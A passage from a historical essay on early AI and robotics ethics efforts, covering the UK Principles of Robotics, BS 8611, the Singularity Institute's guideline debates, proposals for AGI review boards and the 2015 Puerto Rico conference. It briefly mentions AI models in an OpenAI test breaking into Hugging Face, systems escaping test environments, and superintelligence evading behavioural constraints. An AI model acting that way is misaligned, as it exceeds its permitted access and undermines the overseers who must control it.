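The messages are mostly about the reputation of robotics. The authors first said that they wanted to encourage responsible research and that robots could do immense good. They warned that bad practice hurts everyone in the field, and gave the example of scientists working on genetic modification, whose statements to the press they thought no longer carried any weight. They also urged roboticists to address public concerns, show their commitment to high standards and work with experts in social science, law, philosophy and the arts.

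In one message, the group anticipated a later dispute among AI researchers over publishing powerful models. The group favoured open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse, but asked whether openness should have limits when the software controls a machine that can move around and hurt people. It wondered what would happen when "script kiddies", inexperienced hackers who use other people's code, got hold of robots. It did not answer the question of limits, but recommended seeking help with it.

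The last of the seven messages is a promise to contact journalists who publish erroneous accounts of robots. It is the most specific commitment of the seven, and it fits the research councils' original purpose better than it fits a set of safety rules.

### From a web page to a British Standard

The group circulated a draft among British roboticists in February 2011 and presented it at the European Robotics Forum in Sweden in April. EPSRC put the text online that year, and Winfield announced it in May, alongside an article in *New Scientist*. He called it a first draft and a negotiated compromise, and said that EPSRC was collecting comments but had not yet revised the text in response. Boden and colleagues corrected only grammar and consistency when they formally published the principles in the journal *Connection Science* in April 2017, so the comments seem to have changed nothing.

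For six years, the principles were mainly a page on a funder's website, although other researchers cited them in a 2015 paper on priorities for AI research. Bryson (2016) admitted in a blog post that she had been unsure whether a web page agreed by some experts was policy. She concluded that anything that guides action is policy, so the principles are policy to the extent that governments, reviewers and companies treat them as necessary.

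The best evidence that anyone used the principles is BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots that the British Standards Institution (BSI) published on 30 April 2016. BSI writes technical standards, which set out agreed ways of designing or testing products. The University of the West of England's *Robot ethics to ethical robots* credits the principles with prompting BSI to form the working group that drafted the standard. The university, where Winfield works, was submitting his research to a national assessment, so it had a reason to make that research look influential. But Bryson also wrote that the principles had heavily influenced the standard, and gave much of the credit to Winfield, who sat on the working group. According to a trade-press review, *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), the standard draws on the principles in clause 5, which contains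 the ethical guidelines.

The standard's wording also makes the connection clear. News Sniffer's *Do no harm, don't discriminate*, a saved copy of a Guardian article, quotes the standard's opening principles. IBTimes UK's *British Standards Institution releases official robot guidelines aimed at keeping humans safe* gives some of the rest.

| Rule of 2010 | What BS 8611 contains |
|---|---|
| 1. No robots designed mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security | The same rule, which both news reports give without the exception |
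| 2. Humans, not robots, are responsible | Nearly the same words |
| 3. Robots are products and should be safe and secure | Robots that are products should be "safe, secure and fit for purpose" |
| 4. No deceptive design that exploits vulnerable users | Deception, whether intended or not, as an ethical hazard, along with anthropomorphism (treating a machine as if it were human) |
| 5. People should be able to find out who is responsible for a robot | The same rule, extended to the robot's behaviour |

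BSI's drafters added a method for assessing ethical risks, which the retreat's participants had not attempted. They defined an ethical harm as anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being, an ethical hazard as a possible source of such harm, and an ethical risk as the probability of the harm given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard. A designer lists the hazards, estimates the risks, reduces them and checks that the measures work. The drafters supplied a table of 20 hazards with suggested measures and ways to verify them. Winfield tried the method on RoboTED, an imaginary teddy bear that sings with a child and lets the parents listen, watch and speak remotely. He went through its psychological, privacy and environmental hazards, rated each risk as high, medium or low, and listed what the maker should do about it.

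Some of the advice is more demanding than anything in the 2010 rules. As a general principle, using a robot should carry no more ethical risk than having a human operator do the same thing. Robots that learn may start to behave differently from others of the same model, so designers and operators should be able to identify each one that has changed. The drafters also discussed a separate system that would monitor a robot's actions for their ethical outcomes, much like the monitoring module Selman suggested for AI around 2014.

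However, BSI states in the foreword to BS 8611 that the document is guidance and that nobody may claim to comply with it. A hospital can therefore ask a supplier for an ethical risk assessment but not for a certificate of compliance. Two careful companies could also assess the same robot differently, and the drafters acknowledged that checking a robot's ethics could give different results with different users.

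BSI withdrew the 2016 edition on 27 March 2023, according to BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), and replaced it with a new one. BSI's *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices* explains that new kinds of robot had brought new ethical hazards. The revisers updated the table of hazards, clause 5 and the clause on verification, according to BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023). More than twelve years after the retreat, then, a standards committee was still maintaining guidance derived from it.

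It is much less clear that the standard changed any robots. In its submission, the University of the West of England had a strong incentive to name a manufacturer that had used BS 8611, but the only robotics company it named had cited a different ethics initiative, run by the engineering society IEEE.

As a funder, EPSRC could have made the principles a condition of its robotics grants, as NIH did with the biologists' guidelines in 1976. There is no sign that it did. Bryson wanted the principles turned into firmer policy or even law, but wrote in 2016 that she had yet to discover how. Winfield later supported a similar condition for robotics funding in an article for Robohub, a robotics news site. He welcomed a draft European Parliament report's proposal that applicants should include a risk assessment, and pointed out that BS 8611 already offered guidance on how to do one.

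### The 2016 review

On 4 April 2016, less than four weeks before BSI published the standard, Britain's main society for AI research held a workshop in Sheffield to review the principles. *Ethical principles of robotics* (Prescott and Szollosy, 2017) describes how it worked. Tony Prescott chaired it, and the organising committee included Winfield and Bryson, who had helped write the principles, and Noel Sharkey, who had signed the Berlin Statement. The organisers invited commentaries on whether the principles were correct about robots and people, whether they covered the important issues, and whether they were specific enough to help developers, users or lawmakers. They accepted all fourteen commentaries they received.

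The participants then discussed and voted on fourteen proposed amendments, additions or reflections. Prescott and Szollosy report that nine passed by majority vote. They say that six had at least 67 per cent support and one had 53 per cent, while several others had between 33 and 47 per cent. Those figures account for only seven of the nine majorities, leaving two unexplained.

The clearest result was unanimous agreement that the principles should be amended through "a thorough and inclusive process". No such process seems to have followed. Boden and colleagues submitted their paper four months after the workshop and stated that it was not meant to revise the principles. Nobody was responsible for updating the text, whereas BSI has a committee that reviews its standard.

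The commentaries found several kinds of gaps. In *Analysis of the EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, Gning, Davis and colleagues (2017) argued that the five rules overlap and probably do not cover the challenges future research will bring. In *Reflections on the EPSRC principles of robotics*, Aurora Voiculescu pointed out that the principles lack a clear definition of a robot. This matters particularly for rule 5, because a country that wants a register has to decide which machines belong on it.

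Michael Szollosy wrote the workshop's report and co-edited the collected commentaries. In *EPSRC Principles of Robotics* (2017), he argued that the principles had not lasted because the people at the retreat did not adequately understand what it means to be human.

Szollosy was at least premature in saying that the principles had not endured. BSI has kept using them, and Robohub's *The 5 Laws of Robotics* (2023) reports that its writer's own guidelines matched them more closely than any others. Bryson also sees the same five ideas in the AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019, although similar wording can't show where the OECD got them. Szollosy's explanation isn't very convincing either, because a better theory of human nature would not have fixed the principles' most obvious weaknesses, which are the undefined exception for national security, the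 missing register and the lack of anyone to enforce or revise them.

Bryson defended the principles by arguing that policy documents should be hard to change, because they are meant to guide people steadily. She said taxpayers and participants had invested a good deal in the principles, so only a text with at least as much investment behind it should replace them. She conceded that none of the authors she had spoken to was entirely happy with the result, but said they all respected the process. The argument about investment is weak, since by her own account the group wrote the rules largely on the last day of a meeting that did not require any. Her point about stability is better, but it applies more to a text that people already rely on than to one released as a draft for debate.

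A note from a University of Oxford project suggests judging the principles by that original purpose. Its writers thought that keeping a code of ethics open to discussion was at least as important as getting it right. The principles did well by this measure, since people were still arguing about them in detail six years later, but academic debate does not protect hospital patients from badly designed robots.

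### Boddington on safety and responsibility

Paula Boddington's criticism of rule 3 was more practical. The rule treated a robot as safe if its maker had followed a sound process, as with a car or a power tool. Boddington (2017) replied in *EPSRC principles of robotics* that consumer law already required products to be safe and fit for purpose, so the rule was redundant unless it explained what safety meant in the places where people would use robots.

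Her example is a hospital robot that helps elderly patients drink, since dehydration is a common and serious problem on wards. The robot works perfectly and never spills, scalds anyone or gives a patient too much, so an inspector who tested only the robot would find nothing wrong. But patients who drink more may wet the bed more often, and staff may respond by fitting catheters. Some patients then become incontinent, rarely recover and need specialist accommodation before they can leave hospital. Others fall on the way to the toilet.

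Boddington also thought that rule 2 left a problem unsolved. If a robot cannot be responsible, whenever it replaces a care assistant, the assistant's responsibilities must pass to someone else or disappear. People who would once have blamed a careless nurse may instead see a difficulty in operating a machine. The hospital may not know which responsibilities it has lost, because junior staff do much of the work that matters to patients without managers noticing. For example, a care assistant who brings a patient a drink may also see that the patient is confused.

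Boddington concluded that naming one responsible person, as rule 5 suggests, might be unrealistic, and that designers should test robots where they will be used, with the people who work there. The principles partly addressed the first point by allowing designers and users to share liability, but this provision was meant for robots that malfunction, and the robot in Boddington's example never malfunctions.

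Bryson would answer that robots are no different from other manufactured goods, and that existing law should be adequate to protect consumers and manufacturers. This answer works well when a robot crushes someone's hand but badly for the hydration robot, because each person in the chain may have acted lawfully and reasonably. Boddington had the stronger argument here, although her remedy is also hard to turn into a rule that an outsider could check. Requiring a test on a real ward before the robot is sold would be a start.

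### Whether AI agents are tools

Boden and colleagues called robots "simply tools of various kinds, albeit very special tools". They meant partly that a human is always legally and morally responsible for what a robot does, and partly that robots pursue goals humans specify. Participants at the 2016 workshop hotly debated whether robots could ever be more than tools. In 2017, a draft European Parliament report raised the possibility of treating some autonomous robots as "electronic persons".

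Bryson had argued against building anything that might deserve such a status. She reasoned that robots are property and that owning a person is wrong, so manufacturers should not make robots that are persons. A more immediate reason to keep responsibility with humans is that a company whose robot had hurt someone would have an incentive to blame the robot, especially if the robot had no money to pay damages.

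The claim that humans are responsible still works well for AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Nobody ordered the break-in at Hugging Face, but OpenAI had built the models and was running the test. The Principles of Robotics allowed for this kind of case, stating that designers sometimes have to think ahead because a robot may learn and adapt, and that a human remains responsible even if the robot's actions turn out to break the law.

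The idea that a tool pursues only the goals people give it is more misleading. In 2011 one of Winfield's readers gave the example of a program that trades on the stock market. People set its goals but do not choose every step it takes, so responsibility gets "smeared" across the operator, the programmer and whoever wrote its ethical standards. Winfield replied that designers must work harder to make a robot safe when it has more autonomy. He thought engineers knew how to do that reasonably well, through good design, standards and rigorous testing. He compared such robots to domestic animals, which people expect to be safe but not to make ethical judgements.

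His reply was reasonable for the robots of 2011. It depends on engineers testing a system thoroughly before they release it, which is much harder when the system can write its own software, use other people's websites and escape the test environment. By 2023 some roboticists were treating autonomy as a central problem. *Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, by Fisher, Slavkovik and colleagues, reports on a seminar that concentrated on robots able to decide and act without direct human oversight.

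BS 8611 left out AI agents. The foreword to its 2016 edition acknowledges that it does not address "non-embodied autonomous systems", meaning systems without a physical body. Of the principles, Rule 5 would need the most work to cover AI agents. Bryson illustrated it by saying that if a robot smashes into your house, you should be able to find its owner as easily as a car's, from a number plate or a serial number. An AI agent that damages a company's servers leaves no machine to inspect, and its operator may be running many copies on rented computers abroad. A register of owners would help only if each agent also carried an identifier that its victims could read.

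## The Singularity Institute and the AGI research community, 2011–2013

The people who worried most about AGI took no part in the AAAI panel or the British retreat. Their main organisation in the United States, the Singularity Institute, had published safety guidelines for AI developers in 2001. Between 2011 and 2013 its staff and supporters often discussed how to make AI researchers more careful. Some wanted a new set of guidelines, but none seems to have appeared.

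### The institute's guidelines of 2001

Eliezer Yudkowsky was 21 when he launched a book-length design for "Friendly AI", meaning AI that would stay benevolent while it improved itself. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2001) described the text as background to another document, the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI, which contained the institute's actual recommendations. (SIAI was the institute's abbreviation.)

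Yudkowsky did not gather researchers to write either document. The institute circulated a preliminary version of the design to academics and futurists a few weeks before the launch, according to his announcement, *"Friendly AI" now open for commentary*. Outsiders could comment on a design he had already worked out, whereas the biologists of 1975 had voted on their text.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought the guidelines were too vague to restrain anyone. Several of them dealt with how an AI should learn and correct its highest goal. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Hibbard pointed out that these guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, and left their meaning to the programmers or the AI itself. A wealthy company could choose definitions that served its interests and still claim to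 follow the guidelines.

Hibbard also objected to the institute's view of government. Yudkowsky had written that he would expect any regulations Congress adopted to be "completely unworkable". He thought the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who were also the most likely to handle the problem well. Hibbard replied that corporations and governments would own the largest AIs and would build their own values into them, whatever the researchers wanted. He called for an agency that would monitor AI development and enforce rules, much as governments already did for cars and household chemicals.

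Hibbard drafted an enforceable regulation at the institute's request. His draft is one of the few attempts in this circle to write a rule for other people's projects, but there is no sign that the institute acted on it.

Hibbard was right to criticize the wording, since the guidelines were principles rather than requirements. Yudkowsky could fairly have answered that nobody knew how to define the terms, because defining them was most of the research problem. He later proposed Collective Volition, a different theory in which an AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), Hibbard agreed that this removed the undefined words, but complained that it still ignored the politics of the years before such an AI existed.

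### What the institute planned in 2011

In February 2011, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed Jasen Murray and other institute staff and asked for a list of everything they were doing. According to his notes, Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality and planned to attend an AGI conference at Google, where he hoped to meet people who might later join a team to build Friendly AI. Other staff were trying to publish academic papers, partly to improve the institute's prestige, and Murray ran a programme for visiting fellows. Nobody mentioned guidelines or a plan to bring researchers together to write them, though Murray added in a comment that he assumed AI safety outreach was also a significant goal.

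The interview suggests one reason. The staff said their mission was ultimately to ensure that someone built Friendly AI before anyone built the unfriendly kind, and they were laying the groundwork for a project that could cost several million dollars a year. A group that hopes to build the first safe AGI itself has less reason to write rules for its rivals. The staff were also reluctant to release knowledge that would help people build AGI in general, and detailed design advice might have included such knowledge.

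Six months later the Singularity Institute published its first *Strategic Plan* (2011), which treats academics mainly as a source of recruits. It includes visits to universities to look for researchers and contact with professors who could point students towards the institute's ideas. The priorities for 2011–2012 were research for a public audience, outreach and fundraising, better management, and the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that drew about 1,000 people, and did not include guidelines. The plan lists workshops or seminars on AI among the things the institute would do if its fundraising grew by $500,000 and stayed at that level. The staff had told Karnofsky that the institute spent about that much in a year.

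Supporters of the institute were thinking more directly about laboratories outside it. At a training camp in 2011, some of them spent an evening on ways to reduce the risk from AI. The write-up, *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* (2011), recommends convincing as many AI researchers as possible to think about safety, so that whoever made a breakthrough would handle it carefully. This would have been cheaper than building Friendly AI first, but a laboratory with a safety culture still needs to know what to do differently in its daily work.

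Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's executive director in 2011, took up the same idea. In *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers* (2012) he described a study of scientists who had stopped work they came to see as dangerous, or had moved into advocacy because of it. He wanted to know what makes scientists worried enough to act. One of the scientists was Michael Michaud, who had resigned from SETI, the search for signals from other civilisations. The same interest in precedents later led to Grace's history of Asilomar.

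*How can I reduce existential risk from AI?* (Muehlhauser 2012) listed safety promotion among the things people could do. One commenter called it a clear winning strategy, but others doubted that persuasion would help. One replied that AI researchers already tended to expect their systems to be both safe and powerful, so if they were told that AGI would be powerful and dangerous, they might believe only the part about power and work harder. Another pointed out that manufacturers often supply whatever level of safety their customers will pay for, so influencing designers might achieve little. Nobody in the discussion had evidence about how AI researchers reacted to such warnings.

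### A proposal to publish research guidelines

The clearest suggestion for new guidelines was *Publish AI Research Guidelines*, a supporter's short proposal posted in 2012 on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky had started. It was one of many ideas in a thread about how the institute could reduce risk. The thread is archived under the title of another suggestion, *Establish a scholarship to collect information on young talent*. Another participant credited the guideline ideas to John Maxwell.

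The proposal starts from the institute's view that research on Friendly AI should advance faster than AI research in general. Some general AI research might help with friendliness, while some might be useful only for building an unfriendly system. Maxwell thought it would be much easier to persuade researchers to change direction than to quit, so the institute could publish recommendations about which lines of work to pursue.

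He acknowledged that someone would have to understand every major area of AI research well enough to judge its relevance, and would also need a good idea of what a friendly design might look like. He was not sure whether the guidelines should identify the most dangerous lines of research or leave them out.

One reply is the best evidence that anyone with institutional backing intended to write such a document. The commenter believed that the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Nick Bostrom's group at Oxford, was working on guidelines and might have them ready once Bostrom finished his book, and thought Bostrom had said he would involve the Singularity Institute. This is a tentative, second-hand recollection. Bostrom's book, *Superintelligence*, came out in 2014, and no joint guidelines seem to have followed. The book does contain one principle, that people should develop superintelligence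 only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. The last of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles has nearly the same wording.

Another proposal in the thread was to persuade the organisations that fund AI research to change their grant criteria, which might take less effort than persuading researchers one by one. This was closer to what had worked for recombinant DNA, where NIH had used its power to set conditions for grants in 1976. The proposer said they had no experience of academia and asked for someone to confirm how grants worked. Someone else suggested lobbying for regulation with official audits, and thought a "safe AI" certificate might become a condition of some grants or a selling point for companies, even if the standard could not guarantee safety.

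An earlier LessWrong comment gives one reason some people in this community might not have wanted guidelines at all. In *What are your most important disagreements with other FHI/SIAI people?*, a commenter warned that safety guidelines for "oracle" AI, a system that only answers questions, could make it harder to argue against building AGI. The commenter's concern was that developers who believed the guidelines dealt with AGI's safety issues might be worse informed than developers who had never considered safety.

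It is reasonable to worry that weak guidelines might falsely reassure developers, and the same worry applies to safety rules in general. But it would have been a poor reason to write nothing, because developers who see no guidelines may also conclude that there is nothing to worry about. A drafter could have said which problems the guidelines did not solve.

### The meetings in New York and Oxford

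After the Singularity Summit in New York in October 2011, the Singularity Institute held a two-day workshop and later published a short report. Participants discussed strategy, especially whole brain emulation, which would mean scanning a human brain in great detail and running a working copy on a computer.

Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reported an informal poll at a workshop during the 2009 Summit, in which the vast majority thought emulation would allow a safer route to AGI. An emulated person would start with human values, and so might be easier to trust than a machine designed from scratch. The 2011 group's best guess, however, was that humanity should not accelerate the technology. Its members thought that research towards emulation would probably teach engineers enough about the brain to build a brain-inspired AI before anyone had a complete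 emulation, and so would bring superintelligence sooner. They put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14 per cent if an AI built from scratch came first.

That figure reflected only personal judgements, and the participants acknowledged many shortcomings in how they had gathered them. The large shift in the majority view over two years matters more here. If the institute had published guidelines in 2009 urging laboratories to work on brain emulation, it might have had to withdraw them in 2011.

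The second important gathering was at Oxford in December 2012, where FHI hosted two linked conferences: the annual meeting of researchers trying to build AGI, and a conference on AGI's impacts. The AGI researchers and the people worried about AGI were now in the same place for several days. This was the most obvious occasion for them to draft shared guidelines, but they presented papers instead. The Singularity Institute offered $1,000 for the best paper on AGI safety, and the prize went to Hibbard, who had criticized the institute in 2003.

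Hibbard's winning paper shows how much the conversation had changed. It examined ways in which an AI that learns about its surroundings might act against its designers' intentions, and proposed an agent that would work in two stages. The agent would first model the world without acting on it, then use the model to choose actions. The paper offered an idea for a design, with a mathematical argument that other researchers could check, and placed no obligation on anyone.

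By 2012 people at the two institutes had spent thousands of hours discussing strategy but had published almost none of this work. They expected much of it to appear in Bostrom's book. An AI researcher who wanted to know what these groups recommended in 2012 had to piece it together from forum posts, whereas biologists who had not attended Asilomar could read the conference's decisions within months.

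### Proposals for how AGI researchers should work

Although nobody wrote shared guidelines, individual authors did tell AGI researchers how to proceed. Ben Goertzel was better placed than most to do this because he was building an AGI himself, the open-source project OpenCog. He had also praised Yudkowsky's 2001 text as the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) thought it unlikely that anyone would find a method that guaranteed friendliness. They rejected the idea that this left only a choice between holding back AGI and plunging recklessly ahead, because developers could still improve the odds.

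"Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness" includes several recommendations about the AI's upbringing. The paper recommends that developers make the AI able to learn ethics in several forms, from explicit rules to practical experience, and then teach it through extensive contact with people, at a pace suited to its stage of development. It also recommends giving the AI a stable hierarchy of goals, so that lesser goals do not push out the important ones. When the system begins to improve itself, the paper says, the early steps should be fairly slow, with people closely involved.

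Other recommendations were about the society around the AI. Goertzel and Pitt wanted to connect AGI closely to the network of people and computers they called the global brain, to help people with opposing views reach consensus, and to create a community of AGIs that would support one another. They also wanted ethical theory and working systems to advance together, and AGI to arrive sooner. They argued that if it came late, computing power would be so plentiful that careless groups could rush ahead by brute force.

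The last recommendation met the strongest opposition. Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon argued in 2012 that safety research should speed up relative to capabilities research, to make the first AGIs more likely to be safe. Goertzel and Pitt believed that AGI was advancing so slowly that practical work was "in no danger of outpacing associated ethical theorizing". Neither side could settle the argument, since it depended on how fast AI would progress. Goertzel, who was trying to build AGI, also had an interest in the answer. The claim that progress was slow was fair in 2012, but it was a bad basis for a standing recommendation, because anyone following it would need to notice when it stopped being true.

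Most of the nine ways also have the weakness that Hibbard found in the institute's guidelines. For example, two developers could disagree about whether an AI's ethical education was rich enough. The advice on self-improvement comes closest to a requirement, but an inspector would still need to know how slow the self-improvement must be and which decisions a person must approve.

In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute, called for a more rigorous approach, a new science of safety engineering. Its practitioners would build systems that pursue what people value and would prove that the systems keep those values as they improve themselves. Yampolskiy and Fox thought much of the existing discussion of machine ethics was misguided,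 including attempts to give rights to all intelligent machines. They also rejected proposals to control an AI simply by constraining its behaviour, because a machine much more intelligent than its designers could probably find a way round their constraints.

Such a proof needs a precise statement of what people value, and nobody had one. Goertzel and Pitt thought a guarantee was probably impossible, so the two papers gave developers incompatible goals. An engineer who accepted Yampolskiy and Fox's standard would not switch on the sort of system Goertzel was trying to build.

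Yampolskiy and Fox also proposed a review process that did not depend on solving the design problem. Universities already had boards that reviewed experiments on human subjects before they began. Similar boards of AI experts could read research proposals and decide whether a project was ordinary AI limited to one kind of task or might lead to AGI. The AI boards could cut off funding for dangerous projects or ban them, while allowing research on safety. The proposal resembles the system of biohazard committees and safety reviews that NIH set up in 1976.

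The main problem for an AI board would have been deciding which projects to stop. A biohazard committee could look up the containment level for the organism an experiment used, but an AI board would have had to guess which of many algorithms might one day contribute to general intelligence. Selman's account of how neural networks surprised the field suggests that a board in 2010 would have guessed badly. It also would not have covered companies that funded their own research, just as NIH's rules did not at first cover private genetics firms.

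Full government regulation could in principle cover those companies. In his 2012 list, Muehlhauser named two writers, Hughes and Daley, who wanted governments to regulate AGI development, and noted that McGinnis opposed it, as did Goertzel and Pitt. He knew of no group campaigning for regulation at the time. The Singularity Institute argued in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that AI's benefits and competitive advantages would make a restrictive global treaty very difficult to enforce. This is a serious objection to a ban, but a much weaker one to requiring laboratories to report large projects or have them reviewed, because such a rule would burden companies less.

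### The turn to mathematics

In its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the Singularity Institute told supporters that it had largely focused on "movement-building" for twelve years, through the Summit, LessWrong and other programmes. It said its community was now large enough for it to find qualified researchers to hire, if donors would pay for them. It planned to spend a much larger share of its money on research in 2013, and early that year it took the name MIRI.

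The research was highly abstract. In 2011 the staff had told Karnofsky that one of their main questions was how to build a system that keeps changing its own source code while its overall goal stays constant. Such a system would have to rely on the reasoning of the version it was about to become, and mathematical logic limits how far a formal system can establish its own reliability. The logician Alfred Tarski had proved that a consistent formal language rich enough to describe arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, because it would then contain a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is false".

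Participants in a workshop in November 2012 found a partial way round this by using probabilities. Let P(φ) be the probability that a system assigns to a sentence φ. The system cannot know all its own probabilities exactly, because it would then run into a sentence such as "my probability for this sentence is below one half". But it can satisfy a slightly weaker condition, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

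if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

The inner P(φ) stands for the system's own description of the probability it assigns to φ. The system can be certain of that probability to within any margin, however small, but never of its exact value. In the troublesome case, the probability is exactly one half, and the system never becomes certain whether it is above or below one half, so no contradiction arises.

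This was progress on a hard problem in logic, but it was far from anything a laboratory could put in a safety manual, and the institute's staff knew that some people doubted its practical value. In *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), published by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell, Karnofsky asked whether the work was likely to directly affect outcomes from AI and whether the institute was targeting the right people. Yudkowsky answered that he had never had much hope for approaching "a random AGI project".

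That remark explains a lot about the institute's priorities, because safety guidelines are meant to influence projects run by people outside the institute, and its most influential thinker did not expect to succeed at that.

In the comments on Muehlhauser's 2012 post, one supporter of the institute's approach made a more hopeful argument for the mathematics. The supporter expected technical work to show how hard the problems were, which designs looked promising and how much of the research ordinary academics could do, and thought good advice would follow from that research. Another commenter worried that the mathematics would reveal the dangers of the institute's own preferred design but little about the many other ways of reaching AGI. The second forecast proved more accurate. Deep learning was taking off at the time, and companies went on to build systems that learned from huge amounts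 of data and bore little resemblance to the formal reasoners MIRI was studying.

### Why nobody wrote new guidelines

The institute's low standing among academics is an obvious explanation. In a November 2011 question-and-answer session, *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?*, a participant claimed that essentially no academics believed the institute was doing high-quality research. The reply listed exceptions, including the philosopher David Chalmers, who considered its work on decision theory a major advance but was frustrated that it had not explained that work better to academics. Karnofsky similarly told the staff that year that he agreed with many of their most controversial views, but saw few impressive achievements and noticed that the best-known people in relevant fields mostly ignored their arguments. The AAAI panel, which included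 some of those people, had expressed overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion.

Few leading researchers would probably have accepted an invitation from the institute to help write rules for AI, but its low standing does not fully explain the lack of a joint text. FHI belonged to Oxford and brought AGI researchers to its own conferences in 2012. According to the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who donated to the institute, Google's lead AGI developer had publicly urged others in the field to listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying". Goertzel, Hibbard and Yampolskiy were all willing to write about safety. The two institutes could have produced a text with this smaller group, even if most of the field had ignored it.

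­

 

Uncertainty about what to recommend explains more. Muehlhauser wrote in 2012 that most researchers on AI risk felt "pretty uncertain" about which interventions would help. In 2011, Karnofsky discussed the institute's work with Tallinn and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contains the discussion and six weeks of emails. Tallinn wanted the institute to develop tools that would make AGI safer, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut a system down if it behaved abnormally. He compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or that it might look very different from what they imagined, and that the actions they thought would defuse it might set it off.

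Karnofsky and Tallinn disagreed about what kind of system needed to be safe. Karnofsky expected AGI to work like Google Maps. It would consider possible actions, predict the result of each, score the results against the user's wishes and display the best plan, leaving a person to decide whether to carry it out. He thought the main danger was misuse by a greedy or malicious user, which research on Friendly AI would do little to prevent. Tallinn answered that a programmer could easily add a loop that carried out the plans automatically, and that competing groups would be under great pressure to make their systems more powerful. Karnofsky thought people would not automate that step until they were very confident it was safe. On this point Tallinn was closer to the truth, since companies now sell AI agents that act with little supervision.

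Guidelines written in 2011 for Karnofsky's system would have restricted who could use it, while guidelines for Tallinn's would have restricted how developers built it.

AGI researchers also had no trusted equivalent of the biologists' containment methods. They could still have agreed on procedures, such as asking outsiders to review a project before it began or running new systems on isolated computers. Doubt about safe designs explains only the lack of design rules. The better explanation for the lack of procedural rules is that the institute hoped to build Friendly AI itself and expected little from other people's projects.

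Open Philanthropy notes that Tallinn later co-founded the Future of Life Institute. That institute's 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico attracted the mainstream researchers whom the Singularity Institute had struggled to reach, although nobody had yet worked out how to build a safe AGI.

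## The Future of Life Institute's meetings of 2015 and 2017

The Future of Life Institute twice got leading AI researchers to sign the same text, which the Singularity Institute had never done. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, founded it in 2014 with Jaan Tallinn and several others. In January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico and then published an open letter about AI research, whose signers agreed only that certain research was worth doing. Two years later it held another conference at Asilomar, where the participants agreed on 23 principles for how they and their employers should behave. Agreement on conduct is harder to reach, and most of the principles are vague.

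### The Puerto Rico conference

The first conference ran from 2 to 5 January 2015 in San Juan. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives no attendance figure but names 79 people in the group photograph. They included Elon Musk, the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher who later co-founded OpenAI. Google had bought DeepMind a year earlier, and one of the founders, Demis Hassabis, was now leading Google's work on general AI, according to the participants' biographies in the institute's *The Future of AI* (2015). Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Muehlhauser and Hibbard also came, as did Margaret Boden, who had helped write the UK Principles of Robotics.

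These people probably came mainly because of who the organisers were. The eleven-member scientific committee included Stuart Russell, Google's research director Peter Norvig, the DeepMind founders, and Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel. Researchers who would have ignored an invitation from the Singularity Institute could not easily dismiss one from DeepMind's founders and from Russell and Norvig, who wrote the field's standard textbook.

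The organisers also barred journalists from the meeting and promised that nobody would share a talk or remark without the speaker's permission, so people from companies could discuss losing control of AI without worrying about headlines.

The programme covered AI's effect on the economy, how and when people might create human-level AI, the intelligence explosion, and the law. The organisers left more than two hours on each of the two full days for free time and small discussions on the beach, but scheduled no session for drafting rules. In 2009 the AAAI panel had judged the idea of an intelligence explosion without its best-known proponents. At this meeting, Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke on the Sunday afternoon in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", and Yudkowsky and Vernor Vinge joined the discussion.

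Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale who attended, was struck by how few participants came from machine ethics, engineering ethics or the study of accidents in complex systems. He concluded that the organisers either knew little about this work or did not consider it a high priority. Wallach, Gomes and colleagues write in *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics* that the participants also paid little or no attention to algorithmic bias, which became a central concern within about two years.

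### The open letter and the research agenda

The institute published its open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), within a week of the conference. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research group that had supported the conference. The letter is short and mild. It mentions "potential pitfalls" but never uses the words "risk" or "danger", and it recommends only more research on making AI robust and beneficial. The closest it comes to a rule is "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

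The letter was mild enough that people who disagreed about much else signed it. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three researchers best known for developing deep learning, as well as Goertzel, who wanted AGI to arrive sooner, and Yudkowsky, whose institute wanted safety research to come before AGI. The Future of Life Institute eventually counted 11,251 signatures.

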